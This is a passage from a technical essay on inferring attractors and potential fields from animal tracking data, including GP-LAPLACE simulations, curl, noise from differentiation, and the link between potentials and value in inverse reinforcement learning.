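In a simulation the true φ is known, so the estimate can be checked against it. The lion study included a simulated test with four agents, and the 2018 paper simulated groups of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Each φ was a sum of two bell-shaped hills. In one version the hills stayed fixed, in another their widths rose and fell with time, and in the third their centres moved. The agents started at rest in random places and moved for 200 time steps, with an acceleration exactly equal to the slope of φ.

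The baseline was a cubic polynomial in x and y for the slope of φ, with no dependence on time. The table gives the mean squared error of the inferred Laplacian, averaged over 10 random sets of starting positions, with the standard deviation across the 10:

| Attractors and method | 4 agents | 8 agents | 12 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, GP-LAPLACE | 6.38 ± 2.84 | 2.20 ± 2.81 | 0.55 ± 0.27 | 0.35 ± 0.39 |
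| Fixed, cubic | 8.27 ± 0.84 | 8.22 ± 0.48 | 8.02 ± 0.13 | 7.99 ± 0.49 |
| Varying, GP-LAPLACE | 62.37 ± 99.9 | 0.88 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.14 |
| Varying, cubic | 23.59 ± 7.23 | 19.15 ± 3.37 | 17.67 ± 1.95 | 19.19 ± 2.59 |
| Moving, GP-LAPLACE | 13.72 ± 20.81 | 2.05 ± 0.96 | 0.78 ± 0.16 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| Moving, cubic | 10.75 ± 2.50 | 8.00 ± 1.19 | 6.73 ± 0.91 | 6.69 ± 0.61 |

With eight or more agents, GP-LAPLACE was far more accurate than the cubic, which often merged the two attractors into one. With four agents and attractors that varied or moved, the cubic did better on average. The standard deviation of 99.9 is larger than its mean, and a squared error can't be negative, so a few runs must have had very large errors. The paper's illustration of moving attractors shows a four-agent run in which GP-LAPLACE follows them closely, but that run was better than the four-agent average.

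More agents help because, when φ can change with time, a single track says almost nothing about the Laplacian. Let the agent be at **p**(t) with acceleration **a**(t), choose any number c, and take

φ(**x**, t) = **a**(t)·(**x** − **p**(t)) + (c/2)·|**x** − **p**(t)|²

The slope of this φ at the agent's position is **a**(t), so φ reproduces the track exactly. Its Laplacian is 2c, which can be negative, positive or zero. To get a definite answer from one track, the method has to assume that the field changes slowly, so that it can compare slopes at different times. With several agents, it can compare slopes at a single moment. Three agents that are not in a line give six numbers, which are just enough to determine a field whose components vary linearly with position, but too few for a field with two attractors.

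The cubic was a weak baseline. Gloaguen and his co-authors had already fitted a φ made of bell-shaped hills, which has the same form as the true φ in the fixed case and would have been a harder test. The simulated agents also followed the model's law of motion, with no friction or jitter, so the results show how well the method works when that law is correct. Cobb, Everett and colleagues have published the code for *GP LAPLACE*, and each test should take no more than 20 minutes to repeat on an ordinary computer.

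### The lion

The lion's fixes were about 84 minutes apart on average, and two waterholes lay near attractors that the model inferred from them.

The match between attractors and waterholes is encouraging, but it's hard to say how much, because a map with many or broad attractors will have some near waterholes by chance. To judge the match, we would need to know how often two random points in the lion's range would be as close to attractors as the waterholes are. Even then, the test would be weak because it includes only one animal and two waterholes.

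Some apparent attraction is also unavoidable when the method uses accelerations. For any fixed place **q**, whether or not the lion cares about it,

d/dt[(**x** − **q**)·**v**] = |**v**|² + (**x** − **q**)·**a**

If the lion stays within a limited range, the left side averages to zero over a long enough period, so the average of (**q** − **x**)·**a** equals the average squared speed. The lion's acceleration towards **q**, weighted by its distance from **q**, is therefore positive on average for every place on the map. This happens because the lion has to keep turning back to stay in its range, and each turn looks like a pull under the Newtonian assumption. Since the average is positive everywhere, only the local pattern of accelerations can single out a waterhole.

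That local pattern may be misleading. Like the slowing animal in the earlier example, a lion that slows down to drink is accelerating away from the water, and it does so again if it leaves the way it came. A lion that curves around a waterhole without stopping, however, accelerates towards it. It would therefore help to know what the lion was doing near the two waterholes, and whether the attractors still appear when velocities are used instead of accelerations.

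### The shearwaters

Cobb and Markham did use velocities for their own animals, Scopoli's shearwaters, seabirds that nest on Mediterranean islands. The tracks came from an earlier navigation experiment led by Enrica Pollonara, in which researchers released birds 400 kilometres from their colony. The 2018 analysis used four of the birds that could not smell and four control birds.

The control birds mostly flew straight home. On the map, which covered 48 hours, the release point appeared as a source for the first few hours and the colony as an attractor towards the end. When the map was averaged over time, parts of the Corsican coast were also attractors. The birds that could not smell flew north until they reached southern France, and the map showed an attractor along that coast. Pollonara's team had already suggested that these birds either followed coastlines to search for the way home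 or recognised landmarks there.

The method had no map of the coast or colony, so it recovered real features from movement alone. Their relation to the birds' utility is less clear. The release point was a source because researchers had carried the birds there, and nothing suggests that the birds disliked it. The French coast may have been a means of finding home, like the ford in the river example.

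The changes over time are also easy to misread, because an attractor can strengthen as the birds approach it without any change in what they want. The control birds presumably wanted to get home from the moment of release, yet the colony became an attractor only near the end. When birds fly straight towards a point at constant speed, the divergence of velocity is minus the speed divided by the distance left, so it is 40 times weaker at 400 kilometres than at 10. It is weaker at a distance because birds far from their goal fly along nearly parallel lines.

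The simulated tests give limited reason to trust these maps. They measured accuracy using accelerations, and GP-LAPLACE did worse than the cubic with four agents when attractors varied or moved. Each group of shearwaters had four birds. For both species, the evidence for the maps is that the inferred attractors look close to known features. A stricter test would fit the field to some of the birds and predict the paths of the others. *Potential Field* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2019) used a similar test. It represented the influences on moving agents as potential fields and evaluated the result by how well it predicted future movement on three public datasets.

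### Errors from fitting in two stages

Differentiating positions magnifies their errors. Suppose each fix is off by about 10 metres, independently of the others. With fixes a minute apart, simple differences give velocities with an error of about 0.85 km/h and accelerations with an error of about 88 km/h², compared with an actual acceleration of 1 km/h² for the slowing animal in the earlier example. With hourly fixes the error in the acceleration falls to about 0.02 km/h², but the observer misses everything that happens between fixes.

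*Inferring the dynamics of underdamped stochastic systems* (Brückner, Ronceray and Broedersz, 2020) shows that, for agents that follow a noisy second-order law, fitting forces to simple differences recovers only two-thirds of a linear friction force. This happens even with perfect fixes, however short the interval between them, because the noise in the motion affects both the estimated velocity and the estimated acceleration and creates a false relation between them. Measurement error adds a bias that grows as the interval Δ shrinks. The paper gives this growth as 1/Δ³, but *Comment on "Inferring the Dynamics of Underdamped Stochastic Systems"* (Low, 2026) corrects it to 1/Δ for the range of errors in which the calculation holds.

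Cobb and Markham note that smoothing the whole track with a Gaussian process magnifies noise less than taking simple differences. But the smoothing happens before the field enters the model. The second stage then treats the smoothed accelerations as data, and its fitting formulas don't account for each acceleration's margin of error.

Ecologists often work in two stages like this, and Dupont, McClintock and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions*, measured how this affects the estimates. They simulated animals drawn to or repelled by three features of a landscape and added errors to the positions. The two-stage procedure cleaned the tracks with a standard random-walk model and then estimated the attraction. The joint procedure estimated the true track and the attraction together. When the errors were large, at 50 per cent on a scale relative to the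 animals' speed, the two-stage procedure underestimated one attraction by about 60 per cent, while the joint procedure underestimated it by 2.5 per cent. Once errors passed 20 per cent, the two-stage procedure's 95 per cent confidence intervals never contained the true values.

They found a similar gap in the tracks of 12 narwhal from the Canadian Arctic, where many satellite fixes were off by several kilometres. The joint model estimated a preference for deep water more than three times as strong as the two-stage estimate. It put the average speed at 6.5 km/h, compared with 481,781 km/h from the two-stage method. The bias may be a different size in GP-LAPLACE, because the simulated animals followed the joint model's own law, which favoured that model, and because the first stage used a different smoother. But the same cause applies to GP-LAPLACE, since a smoother that contains no attractors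 tends to flatten the movements that attractors produce.

Berlinghieri and colleagues found that fitting the two components of a field independently often gives inaccurate estimates of its divergence, though Torney and colleagues expected it to make little difference to the tracks themselves. Berlinghieri's group compared this approach with one that models the converging and rotating parts of a current separately. With 55 velocity readings from 19 buoys in the Gulf of Mexico, the independent fit showed no convergence in an area where oceanographers expected it, while the alternative did. With twice the data, both methods showed the convergence. The independent fit had the lower divergence error in two of seven simulated cases.

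Turning the map's axes by 45 degrees could also move the attractors that GP-LAPLACE finds, because it learns a separate kernel for each component of the field. Berlinghieri and colleagues prove that, for kernels that treat all directions alike, the fitted field rotates with the data only if both components have the same kernel.

### What the map adds to a density map

A simpler picture is a density map of the animal's locations, which ecologists call the utilisation distribution. *The Langevin diffusion as a continuous-time model of animal movement* (2018) objects that earlier potential surfaces measured how much a place interested the animal but were not directly connected to this distribution. Michelot (2024), in *Multiscale modelling of animal movement with persistent dynamics*, builds the connection into the second-order law of motion with friction and noise.

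Since φ is then the logarithm of the long-run density, up to a scale and a constant, an observer with a good density map could calculate the Laplacian without velocities or accelerations. The tracks still help when the density map is poor, because they show which way the animal moved at each fix, but this information is weaker when fixes are sparse. When Michelot thinned simulated tracks, the estimated pull of features that varied over short distances fell almost to zero, while the pull towards the centre of the range remained. Waterholes are likely to be among the features whose estimated pull is lost.

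GP-LAPLACE is more useful when φ changes with time or the animals haven't settled into a range. The shearwaters made one journey each, so their tracks had no long-run density to estimate. A density map of those tracks also wouldn't distinguish places the birds were leaving from places they were approaching. With only four birds, however, anyone can tell which is which from a plot of the tracks with times marked on it. The method would be more useful for large numbers of animals whose tracks are too tangled to read by eye, and the simulations suggest it would also be more accurate there.

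Paun, Husmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring spatially varying animal movement characteristics using a hierarchical continuous‐time velocity model*, worked closer to that scale, with six years of tracking data from the Serengeti wildebeest migration. They also linked Gaussian processes in layers, but they mapped how fast the animals moved and how long they kept to a heading, and did not model attraction. The maps showed the main migration routes. Their faster fitting procedure can handle more than a million fixes within hours. By contrast, the computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of fixes, and GP-LAPLACE switches to an approximation above 1,000 fixes.

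## When no potential fits the movement

Under either law of motion, the observer turns a track into a field of arrows and looks for a surface φ whose slopes match them. For some fields, no such surface exists. An animal that repeatedly walks a circuit in the same direction can produce such a field.

### Curl and closed loops

The curl measures how strongly a field of arrows turns about a point. In two dimensions it is a single number:

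curl **V** = ∂Vᵧ/∂x − ∂Vₓ/∂y

If **V** is the gradient of a smooth φ, its curl is ∂²φ/∂x∂y − ∂²φ/∂y∂x, which is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. A field with non-zero curl anywhere therefore has no potential.

Zero curl guarantees a potential only if the region has no holes. Suppose an animal circles a lake with velocity (−y, x)/r², where r is the distance from the middle of the lake. The curl is zero everywhere on land, but the movement fails a stricter condition. Along any path, the change in φ is the sum of the velocity's components in the direction of travel, each multiplied by the distance covered. This sum must be zero around every closed loop, because φ has only one value at the starting point. Around the lake it is 2π, so no φ fits.

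Now take an agent that patrols open ground with velocity

**V** = (−y, x)

One kilometre from the centre, the agent walks anticlockwise at 1 km/h and completes a lap in 2π, or about 6.28, hours. Under the first-order law, φ must rise by 1 with every kilometre, so after a lap it would have to be about 6.28 higher at the same point. This is impossible because a fixed function of position has only one value at each point. The velocity field has a curl of 2 and zero divergence everywhere, so a map of attractors would show none.

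Half a lap would not reveal the problem, because the angle around the centre, measured in radians, is a φ that fits it perfectly. The contradiction appears only when the agent completes the loop.

Preferences can form a loop too. *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning* (Niu, Bi and van Wyk, 2026) gives the example of rock, paper, scissors. In a standard model of a population playing the game, successful strategies spread and the shares of the three strategies cycle forever. No single-valued potential produces that motion. An animal that prefers grass when it is at water, shade when it is at grass, and water when it is in shade would cycle in a similar way.

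Under the Newtonian law, a potential does fit the same patrol perfectly. The agent's acceleration is (−x, −y), which is the slope of φ = −r²/2. An observer who assumes this law would therefore infer an attractor at the centre of the circle, where the agent never goes. Adding friction c changes the required slope to (−x − cy, −y + cx), which has curl 2c, so no potential fits if there is any friction. The agent needs a steady supply of energy to keep up its speed against friction, and a fixed potential supplies no net energy over a closed loop.

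### Splitting a field in two

The Helmholtz decomposition writes a field as a gradient plus a circulating part:

**V** = ∇φ + rot ψ, where rot ψ = (∂ψ/∂y, −∂ψ/∂x)

The arrows of rot ψ run along the contour lines of ψ instead of up its slope. Berlinghieri and colleagues explain that the field's divergence depends only on φ and its curl only on ψ. For the patrol, φ is constant and ψ is −r²/2.

Some fields can belong to either the gradient part or the rotational part. A steady drift to the east, (1, 0), is the gradient of φ = x and also rot ψ for ψ = y. *Intrinsic Gaussian Vector Fields on Manifolds* (2023), which deals with curved surfaces, puts fields with neither curl nor divergence in a third category, called harmonic. An observer who tracks animals across a small area has to decide how to classify such a drift.

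Suppose an agent spirals in towards a waterhole with velocity −0.1(x, y) + (−y, x). The best-fitting potential is φ = −0.05r², which correctly makes the waterhole an attractor, but its gradient accounts for only 1 per cent of the agent's squared speed. An agent that followed φ alone would walk straight to the water at about a tenth of the speed. A regression that allows only gradients would treat the circling as noise.

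With random jitter, the fitted potential has an exact meaning. For a first-order agent that has settled into a range, Frishman and Ronceray write the force as

**F** = **u** + D∇ln P

Here P is the long-run density of positions, D is σ²/2, and **u** is the average velocity at each place. Since the density is steady, the flow P**u** has zero divergence. A least-squares fit of a sufficiently flexible φ to a long track leaves a remainder that, multiplied by P, also has zero divergence, so the fitted φ must be D ln P plus a constant, however strong the circulation. The same relation holds for an agent that follows a potential alone, but if **u** is large, φ describes only where the agent spends its time and does little to predict which way it will go next.

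### Methods that do and do not require a gradient

GP-LAPLACE assumes that the field is the gradient of some potential φ, which would have no curl, but it fits the field's two components independently, so the result need not be a gradient. Berlinghieri and colleagues prove that using independent components with kernels that treat all directions alike amounts to assuming that the diverging and circulating parts of the field are equally large. Under GP-LAPLACE's prior, the field therefore has about as much curl as divergence.

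Cobb and Markham give the formula for the curl, and their model already estimates the derivatives it requires, but they report only the Laplacian and the signed score. Mapping the curl with its margin of error would have taken little extra work and would have tested their central assumption. Large curl would mean that the animals were not simply climbing φ. It would not invalidate the attractors, because the circulating part of the movement adds nothing to the divergence.

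One can also build in the assumption of a potential by choosing a kernel that produces only gradient fields. *Learning of Hamiltonian Dynamics with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2023) starts from an ordinary kernel g and uses the matrix of its negated second derivatives, −∇∇ᵀg, as the new kernel. Each column of this matrix is a gradient, so any weighted sum of columns is also a gradient. The lion study cites earlier work that used such kernels for magnetic fields, but does not use them itself.

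A method that can only return gradients will also return one for the patrolling agent. This restriction is not a problem if the observer has independent grounds for believing that a potential exists. Bryan, Basak and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring potential landscapes from noisy trajectories*, tracked a silica bead in an optical trap that they had programmed to act like a landscape with two valleys. Their method sets the force equal to minus the gradient of a potential and estimates that potential together with the measurement error. From 100 runs of 5 milliseconds each, it estimated the barrier between the valleys at 8.6 units of thermal energy, compared with the designed height of 10. An observer tracking a lion has no programmed landscape to justify assuming a potential.

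For animals, the Helmholtz version proposed by Berlinghieri's group is a better starting point. It gives φ and ψ separate kernels and estimates the size of each from the data. *BALLAST* (2025) uses the same construction for drifting ocean buoys. If the estimated circulating part is close to zero in a long record, that is some evidence that a potential exists.

### Is a variable missing?

The patrolling agent may still have a potential that depends on more than position. Perhaps it is heading for a series of posts and its goal changes as it reaches each one. Brillinger's monk seal had a potential of this kind, with two points of attraction active at different times.

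A φ that changes freely with time can fit any single smooth track, but several agents make the reply harder to sustain. Berman, Blickhan and Peherstorfer (2026), in *Leveraging Gauge Freedom for Learning Non-Gradient Population Dynamics of Stochastic Systems*, work through an example due to the mathematician Nicola Gigli, in which N points sit evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and rotate together at angular speed ω. A time-dependent potential does fit them:

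φ(r, θ, t) = (ω/N)·r^N·sin(N(θ − ωt))

The slope of φ is correct at each of the N points, but midway between two neighbours it is equally steep in the opposite direction. With 12 animals on the circuit, this φ predicts that a thirteenth, placed midway between two others, would walk in the opposite direction to the rest. As N grows, the hills become lower and closer together, but their slopes on the circle stay as steep. Gigli proved that every gradient field that fits the rotation behaves like this. The rotation (−ωy, ωx) fits all the points and would also correctly predict the thirteenth animal's movement.

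Memory is a more plausible missing variable than time. Suppose m records the agent's current goal, and each goal has its own surface φ(**x**, m). The agent climbs towards water, then m changes and it climbs towards grass. This describes the movement well, but φ isn't a single potential for the whole system. When the agent returns to the same place with the same goal, φ is back at its starting value, so the changes in m must have lowered it by as much as climbing raised it. The explanation therefore has to include the rule for changing goals, which the observer must also infer.

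The contradiction disappears if the state includes a variable that never returns to an earlier value, such as the number of laps completed. φ can then be the total angle walked, which keeps rising. This may be the right description of a guard who is paid by the lap, but for an animal it mostly restates that the animal keeps walking.

The observer can look for memory by comparing visits to the same place. If the agent sometimes leaves a crossing to the north and sometimes to the east, and what it did earlier predicts which, then position alone is not enough to predict its direction. A patroller leaves each place in the same direction every time, so the observer cannot tell from its track whether it is pursuing a series of goals or following a rotating field. Moving one of the posts might reveal the difference.

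Another option is to fit the field directly, without a potential. Brückner and colleagues let the field, F, depend on velocity as well as position. They fitted this model to human breast cancer cells moving back and forth between two adhesive areas, recorded every 10 minutes, and inferred a separate model from a single cell's track. Simulated tracks looked similar to the real ones. They stress that F describes the cell's regular motion and is not a physical force. It isn't a utility either, because a field of this kind does not rank places.

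### How fast a track yields information

Before trying to split a field, an observer needs enough data to know the field at all. Frishman and Ronceray's bound on the rate of information is easy to calculate for a constant force F:

C = F²/(4D)

C is measured in nats per unit of time, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the force varies from place to place, F² is replaced by its average along the trajectory. A record of duration τ contains Cτ nats, which must exceed the number of quantities the observer wants to estimate. The squared relative error of the fitted force is roughly the number of estimated quantities divided by 2Cτ.

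In the earlier example of a 0.05 km/h pull with jitter of 1 kilometre per square root of an hour, tracking yields 0.00125 nats an hour, or 0.42 nats in two weeks. A constant pull has two components, so the observer needs at least 2 nats, or about 67 days of tracking, to begin to distinguish it from the jitter. A field that varies linearly with position has six coefficients, so it needs 200 days if its average strength is the same. A Gaussian process can produce a smooth map from less data, but most of that map then comes from the prior.

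Frishman and Ronceray tested their error formula on a simulated particle in a two-dimensional trap. The track contained 27.6 bits of information, or about 19 nats, and they fitted six coefficients. The formula predicted a squared relative error of 0.16, and the actual value was 0.15. To avoid fitting noise in more complicated fields, they choose the number of functions that maximises the estimated information minus one standard deviation.

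Circulating forces can be separated out using the direction of time. Playing a film of the agent backwards leaves the density P unchanged but flips the sign of **u**. Multiplying each step by functions of the position at the start of the step, then averaging, gives an estimate of the total force. Using the midpoint of the step instead gives an estimate of **u**. Reversing the film keeps the midpoint the same but reverses the step, so any motion that looks the same in both directions averages to zero.

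The simplest case is the rate at which the agent sweeps out area around its average position:

A = (1/2τ)∫(x dy − y dx)

The patrolling agent sweeps out π square kilometres a lap, or 0.5 square kilometres an hour. An agent driven by a fixed potential and uniform jitter has an average rate of zero, although any finite track will enclose some area by chance. In a simulated six-dimensional system, the method found the plane of circulation from a short track. Measurement error also has little effect on it, since independent errors have no preferred direction in time.

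For the agent spiralling towards water, circulation contributes 5 nats an hour and attraction only 0.05. An observer could therefore be sure that the agent circles long before knowing whether anything draws it inwards.

A zero rate does not prove that a potential exists. An animal that walks half its loops clockwise and half anticlockwise has no net circulation. The cycle may also involve a variable the observer can't see. If an animal walks to water when thirsty and leaves when it has drunk, its position and thirst together trace a loop, but a tracking collar records only movement back and forth along a line. In such cases, Frishman and Ronceray's method gives a lower bound on the rate, which is zero when only one coordinate is observed.

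### Snapshots of a population

An observer who has snapshots instead of tracks cannot detect circulation. Suppose a herd is spread evenly around a circular path, and someone who cannot tell the animals apart photographs it from the air every hour. The photographs look the same whether the herd stands still, walks clockwise or walks anticlockwise.

In general, snapshots show how the density ρ changes, and the velocity field **V** affects this only through the continuity equation:

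∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρ**V**) = 0

Adding any field **w** with ∇·(ρ**w**) = 0 changes the individual paths but not the snapshots. Berman and colleagues call this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a choice that the observations do not determine. Many methods resolve it by choosing the field with the least kinetic energy, which is always a gradient, and so would infer that the herd is standing still. The same ambiguity affects Nakano's method and any other that uses only the distribution of positions at each time.

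Berman's group fit a general field to the snapshots and add a penalty of the analyst's choice on kinetic energy, curl or divergence. In a simulation of particles carried by a turbulent fluid, the penalty on divergence gave the paths closest to the real ones. The team could pick out the right paths because they knew beforehand, and not from the snapshots, that the fluid was incompressible.

On three simulated plasmas, the best method restricted to gradients predicted electric energy with relative errors of 0.070, 0.283 and 0.735. Only the version with the kinetic-energy penalty had lower errors on all three, at 0.062, 0.143 and 0.542. That penalty itself favours gradients, so at least part of the improvement probably came from the model being easier to fit rather than from recovering circulation.

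### Forces between agents

Even complete tracks of every agent may not be enough to determine the forces between them. Suppose three agents stand in a ring, and each pushes the next one east with the same constant force and recoils west. Each agent then receives a push east and an equal recoil west, which cancel, so the tracks are the same whether the pushes are strong or absent.

Anwer, Riess and Hale (2026) simulated this case in *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion*. They added a force of 0.6 to each of the three links. The added forces cancelled, so the tracks differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, even though the force law was clearly wrong. When they rotated one side of each comparison between agents' positions, the same forces no longer cancelled and the tracks differed by up to 0.76.

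The general result uses a sheaf, which here is a network together with a rule for what each linked pair compares. Its first cohomology measures how many independent sets of link forces cancel at every agent. If the force on each link can be any gradient, the tracks determine the forces only when this number is zero. For agents that compare positions directly in a plane, the number is twice the number of independent loops in the network, so it is zero for a chain. Eight elk that all respond to one another have 28 links and 21 independent loops, which gives 42.

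Restricting the form of the forces can remove the ambiguity. Brillinger and his co-authors assumed that the potential between two elk depends only on their distance, which excludes a constant push to the east. But the data must still cover a wide enough range of distances. In one of Anwer's simulations, the fitted law had the correct form, but a narrow range of starting positions made its coefficients wrong by 17 per cent, even though the error in the predicted tracks was below 10⁻⁸. A model with the wrong forces can therefore predict new tracks of the same kind almost perfectly.

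Anwer and colleagues also assume that the observer already knows how each agent responds to its surroundings. They leave open the problem of inferring that response and the interactions between agents together. This joint problem matters for elk because the ecologist wants to know how much of the movement is due to the ground and how much to the other elk.

### How differentiation magnifies noise

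How much differentiation magnifies position errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose each coordinate of a fix has an independent error of typical size s, and the fixes are a time d apart. The estimated velocity is (x₂ − x₁)/d. It contains two independent errors, whose variances add, so its own error is

√2·s/d

The estimated acceleration is (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/d². The middle error counts twice, which gives a variance of (1 + 4 + 1)s² before the division, and the error is

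√6·s/d²

With s = 10 metres and d = 60 seconds, these errors come to 0.24 m/s in velocity and 0.007 m/s² in acceleration, as in the earlier example of fixes a minute apart. For an animal walking at 1 km/h, or 0.28 m/s, the error in velocity is almost as large as the velocity itself. The error in acceleration is enough to take the animal from rest to about 1.5 km/h in a minute.

Estimating curl and divergence requires differentiating again, this time across space. With the same fixes, comparing velocities at points 1 kilometre apart gives a curl with an error of about 1.7 per hour, when the patrol's true curl is 2 per hour.

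Longer intervals reduce the noise quickly, but the agent turns between fixes and the straight line from one fix to the next cuts the corner. For the patrolling agent, whose true speed is 1 km/h and true acceleration 1 km/h², the figures are:

| Time between fixes | Velocity error from noise (km/h) | Speed without noise (km/h) | Acceleration error from noise (km/h²) | Acceleration without noise (km/h²) |
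|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.85 | 1.00 | 88 | 1.00 |
| 15 minutes | 0.057 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 1 hour | 0.014 | 0.96 | 0.024 | 0.92 |
| 3 hours | 0.005 | 0.66 | 0.003 | 0.44 |
| 5 hours | 0.003 | 0.24, in the wrong direction | 0.001 | 0.06 |

If an agent circles counterclockwise and covers between half a lap and a full lap from one position fix to the next, the shorter path between fixes is clockwise, so the estimated curl has the wrong sign. With one fix per lap, the agent appears not to move.

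Brückner and colleagues use better formulas that allow shorter intervals between fixes. They average three neighbouring positions and measure velocity across two intervals, which cancels the largest biases. Their method works until the position error is about as large as the distance the agent covers between fixes. For an animal moving at 1 km/h with 10-metre errors, the shortest usable interval is therefore about 36 seconds. Low adds that the distance covered must exceed the error in every direction. An animal walking quickly along a riverbank may barely move towards or away from the water, so an estimate of the force towards the water would be unreliable.

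With simple differences, the best interval for estimating the patrol's acceleration is about 45 minutes, where noise and corner-cutting each contribute an error of about 5 per cent. Tighter turns are harder to measure. If an animal circles a waterhole at 50 metres and takes 10 minutes a lap, the best interval is about two and a half minutes, and each error is about 20 per cent. Taking fixes more often does not reduce these errors without smoothing, because the limit depends on the size of the turn relative to the position error.

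## Whether movement reveals reward or value

Even if an observer has enough data, finds no circulation and recovers φ accurately, they still have to work out what φ measures. On the three-cell strip, the animal moved toward higher value, not higher reward. The same happens when an agent moves continuously, in which case one equation links its velocity, the value and the reward.

### The slope a planner climbs

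Suppose an agent at position x chooses its velocity u. Moving takes effort at the rate u²/2, and being at x brings reward at the rate R(x). The agent discounts the future at a rate ρ (which meant density in the last section), so a reward t hours away is multiplied by e^(−ρt). The value V(x) is the largest discounted total of reward minus effort that the agent can get starting from x.

In a short time dt, the agent collects (R − u²/2)dt and moves to x + u dt. Its value is therefore

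V(x) = maxᵤ [ (R(x) − u²/2) dt + (1 − ρ dt)·V(x + u dt) ]

For small dt, V(x + u dt) is V(x) + V′(x)·u dt. Cancelling V(x) on both sides and dividing by dt gives

ρV = maxᵤ [ R − u²/2 + V′u ]

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of Bellman's equation. The bracket is largest when u = V′(x), so

u = V′(x) and ρV = R + (V′)²/2

The agent therefore obeys the first-order law exactly, with φ = V. An observer who takes its velocity as the slope of φ recovers the agent's value function, up to a constant. To get the reward, the observer must also know ρ, because the second equation rearranges to R = ρφ − (φ′)²/2.

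Take an agent that moves towards water at x = 0 with velocity u = −kx. Then V = −kx²/2 and R = −k(k + ρ)x²/2, leaving out constants. The slowing animal from earlier is the case k = 1:

| Discount rate ρ (per hour) | Weight of a reward one hour away | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | −0.55x² |
| 2 | 14% | −1.5x² |

Both animals make the same walk and have the same value function. The impatient one gives little weight to being near the water later, so it needs a steeper reward to walk at the same pace.

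In this case the reward and the value at least have the same shape. They need not. If φ is the bell-shaped hill exp(−x²/2), the figures are:

| Distance from the water | φ, or value | Reward if ρ = 0.1 | Reward if ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 km | 0.61 | −0.12 | 1.03 |
| 2 km | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| 3 km | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

At ρ = 0.1, the reward, unlike φ, has a trough about a kilometre from the water, where the animal moves fastest. Effort grows with the square of speed, so a patient animal would rather keep an even pace, and the model can explain the extra speed only if the reward there is low. At ρ = 2, the trough disappears and the reward is roughly twice φ. As ρ grows, R/ρ approaches φ, so the force strategy recovers the shape of the reward if the agent is very short-sighted.

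A planner of this kind can account for any smooth, bounded φ. With R set to ρφ − (φ′)²/2, the total that an agent collects along any path, starting from x₀, is

φ(x₀) − ½∫e^(−ρt)·(u − φ′)² dt

This is largest when u = φ′ throughout. A good fit to the first-order law therefore can't show whether the agent plans. The scale of the agent's preferences also stays unknown, as in the force strategy.

In two dimensions the best velocity is ∇V, which has no curl. Curl in the velocities is therefore as much evidence against this planner as against the force model, and no reward that depends only on position would make the planner follow the patrolling agent's circuit.

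Random jitter adds one term. The best u is still the slope of V, but the reward becomes

R = ρφ − |∇φ|²/2 − (σ²/2)∇²φ

The last term raises the reward where the Laplacian is negative, as it is at the attractors that Cobb and Markham look for. The other two terms can outweigh it, so the Laplacian alone does not show where the reward is high.

Value can also change while the reward stays fixed. Suppose the animal gets nothing on the way but loses ax²/2 if it is still x kilometres from the water at nightfall, T hours from now. Without discounting, its value at time t is −x²/(2(T − t + 1/a)). This function grows steeper as night approaches, so an observer would see an attractor strengthening although the penalty never changed.

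### A gap in a fence

Suppose a long fence has one gap, and a waterhole lies just behind the fence, a kilometre east of the gap. An hour at the water brings a reward of 0.5, and an hour anywhere else brings none. With ρ = 0.1 and the same cost of effort, a place d kilometres' walk from the water has value 5(1 − 0.1d)², and the animal's walking speed there is 1 − 0.1d km/h. If the walk is longer than 10 kilometres, it isn't worth the effort.

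| Place | Walk to the water | Reward per hour | Value | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterhole | 0 km | 0.5 | 5 | stays |
| Gap | 1 km | 0 | 4.05 | 0.9 km/h towards the water |
| Outside the fence, opposite the water | 2 km | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 km/h away from the water |
| Outside the fence, 3 km from the gap | 4 km | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 km/h towards the gap |

Every track from outside passes through the gap. At r kilometres from the gap, the divergence of the velocity is 0.2 − 0.9/r per hour, which is −8.8 at 100 metres. The gap would stand out on a map of attractors, perhaps more clearly than the water, because animals approach the gap from many directions but approach the water from only one.

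The planning formula can correct this, giving a reward of exactly zero at the gap when ρ = 0.1. But an observer who assumes the wrong discount rate infers a nonzero reward there. At ρ = 0.5, the inferred reward away from the water is 0.4 times the value, so the gap gets 1.62 and the place three kilometres from it gets 0.72. At ρ = 0.05, the inferred reward is −0.05 times the value, so the ground appears to get more unpleasant as the animal nears the water.

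The difference between reward and value matters most if someone takes down the fence. The animal standing opposite the water would then walk straight to it. An observer who knows the reward can predict this by solving the planning problem again without the fence, but one who keeps the old φ will predict that the animal first walks a kilometre the other way, because φ still accounts for the fence.

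### From densities to rewards

The formula above depends on a particular model of effort. In *FP-IRL*, Huang, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) propose a more general link between potential and value, and use it to infer an agent's reward and its transition probabilities together. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods require the transition probabilities beforehand, but nobody knows them for a migrating cell.

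Their starting point is the Fokker–Planck equation. If many agents follow the noisy first-order law, their density p changes according to

∂p/∂t = −∇·(p∇φ) + D∇²p

where D is σ²/2. The first term carries the density up the slope of φ, and the second spreads it out. In the long run p settles to a constant times exp(φ/D), as in the monk seal study.

Huang and colleagues apply this equation to the state s and action a together. If each has two components, for example, then (s, a) is a point in four dimensions. They assume that this point follows the noisy first-order law and conjecture that the potential energy of its motion is minus the state-action value Q(s, a), so φ = Q with the sign used here.

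The state-action value is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In the middle cell of the strip, this value is 9 for stepping right, 8.1 for staying and 7.29 for stepping left.

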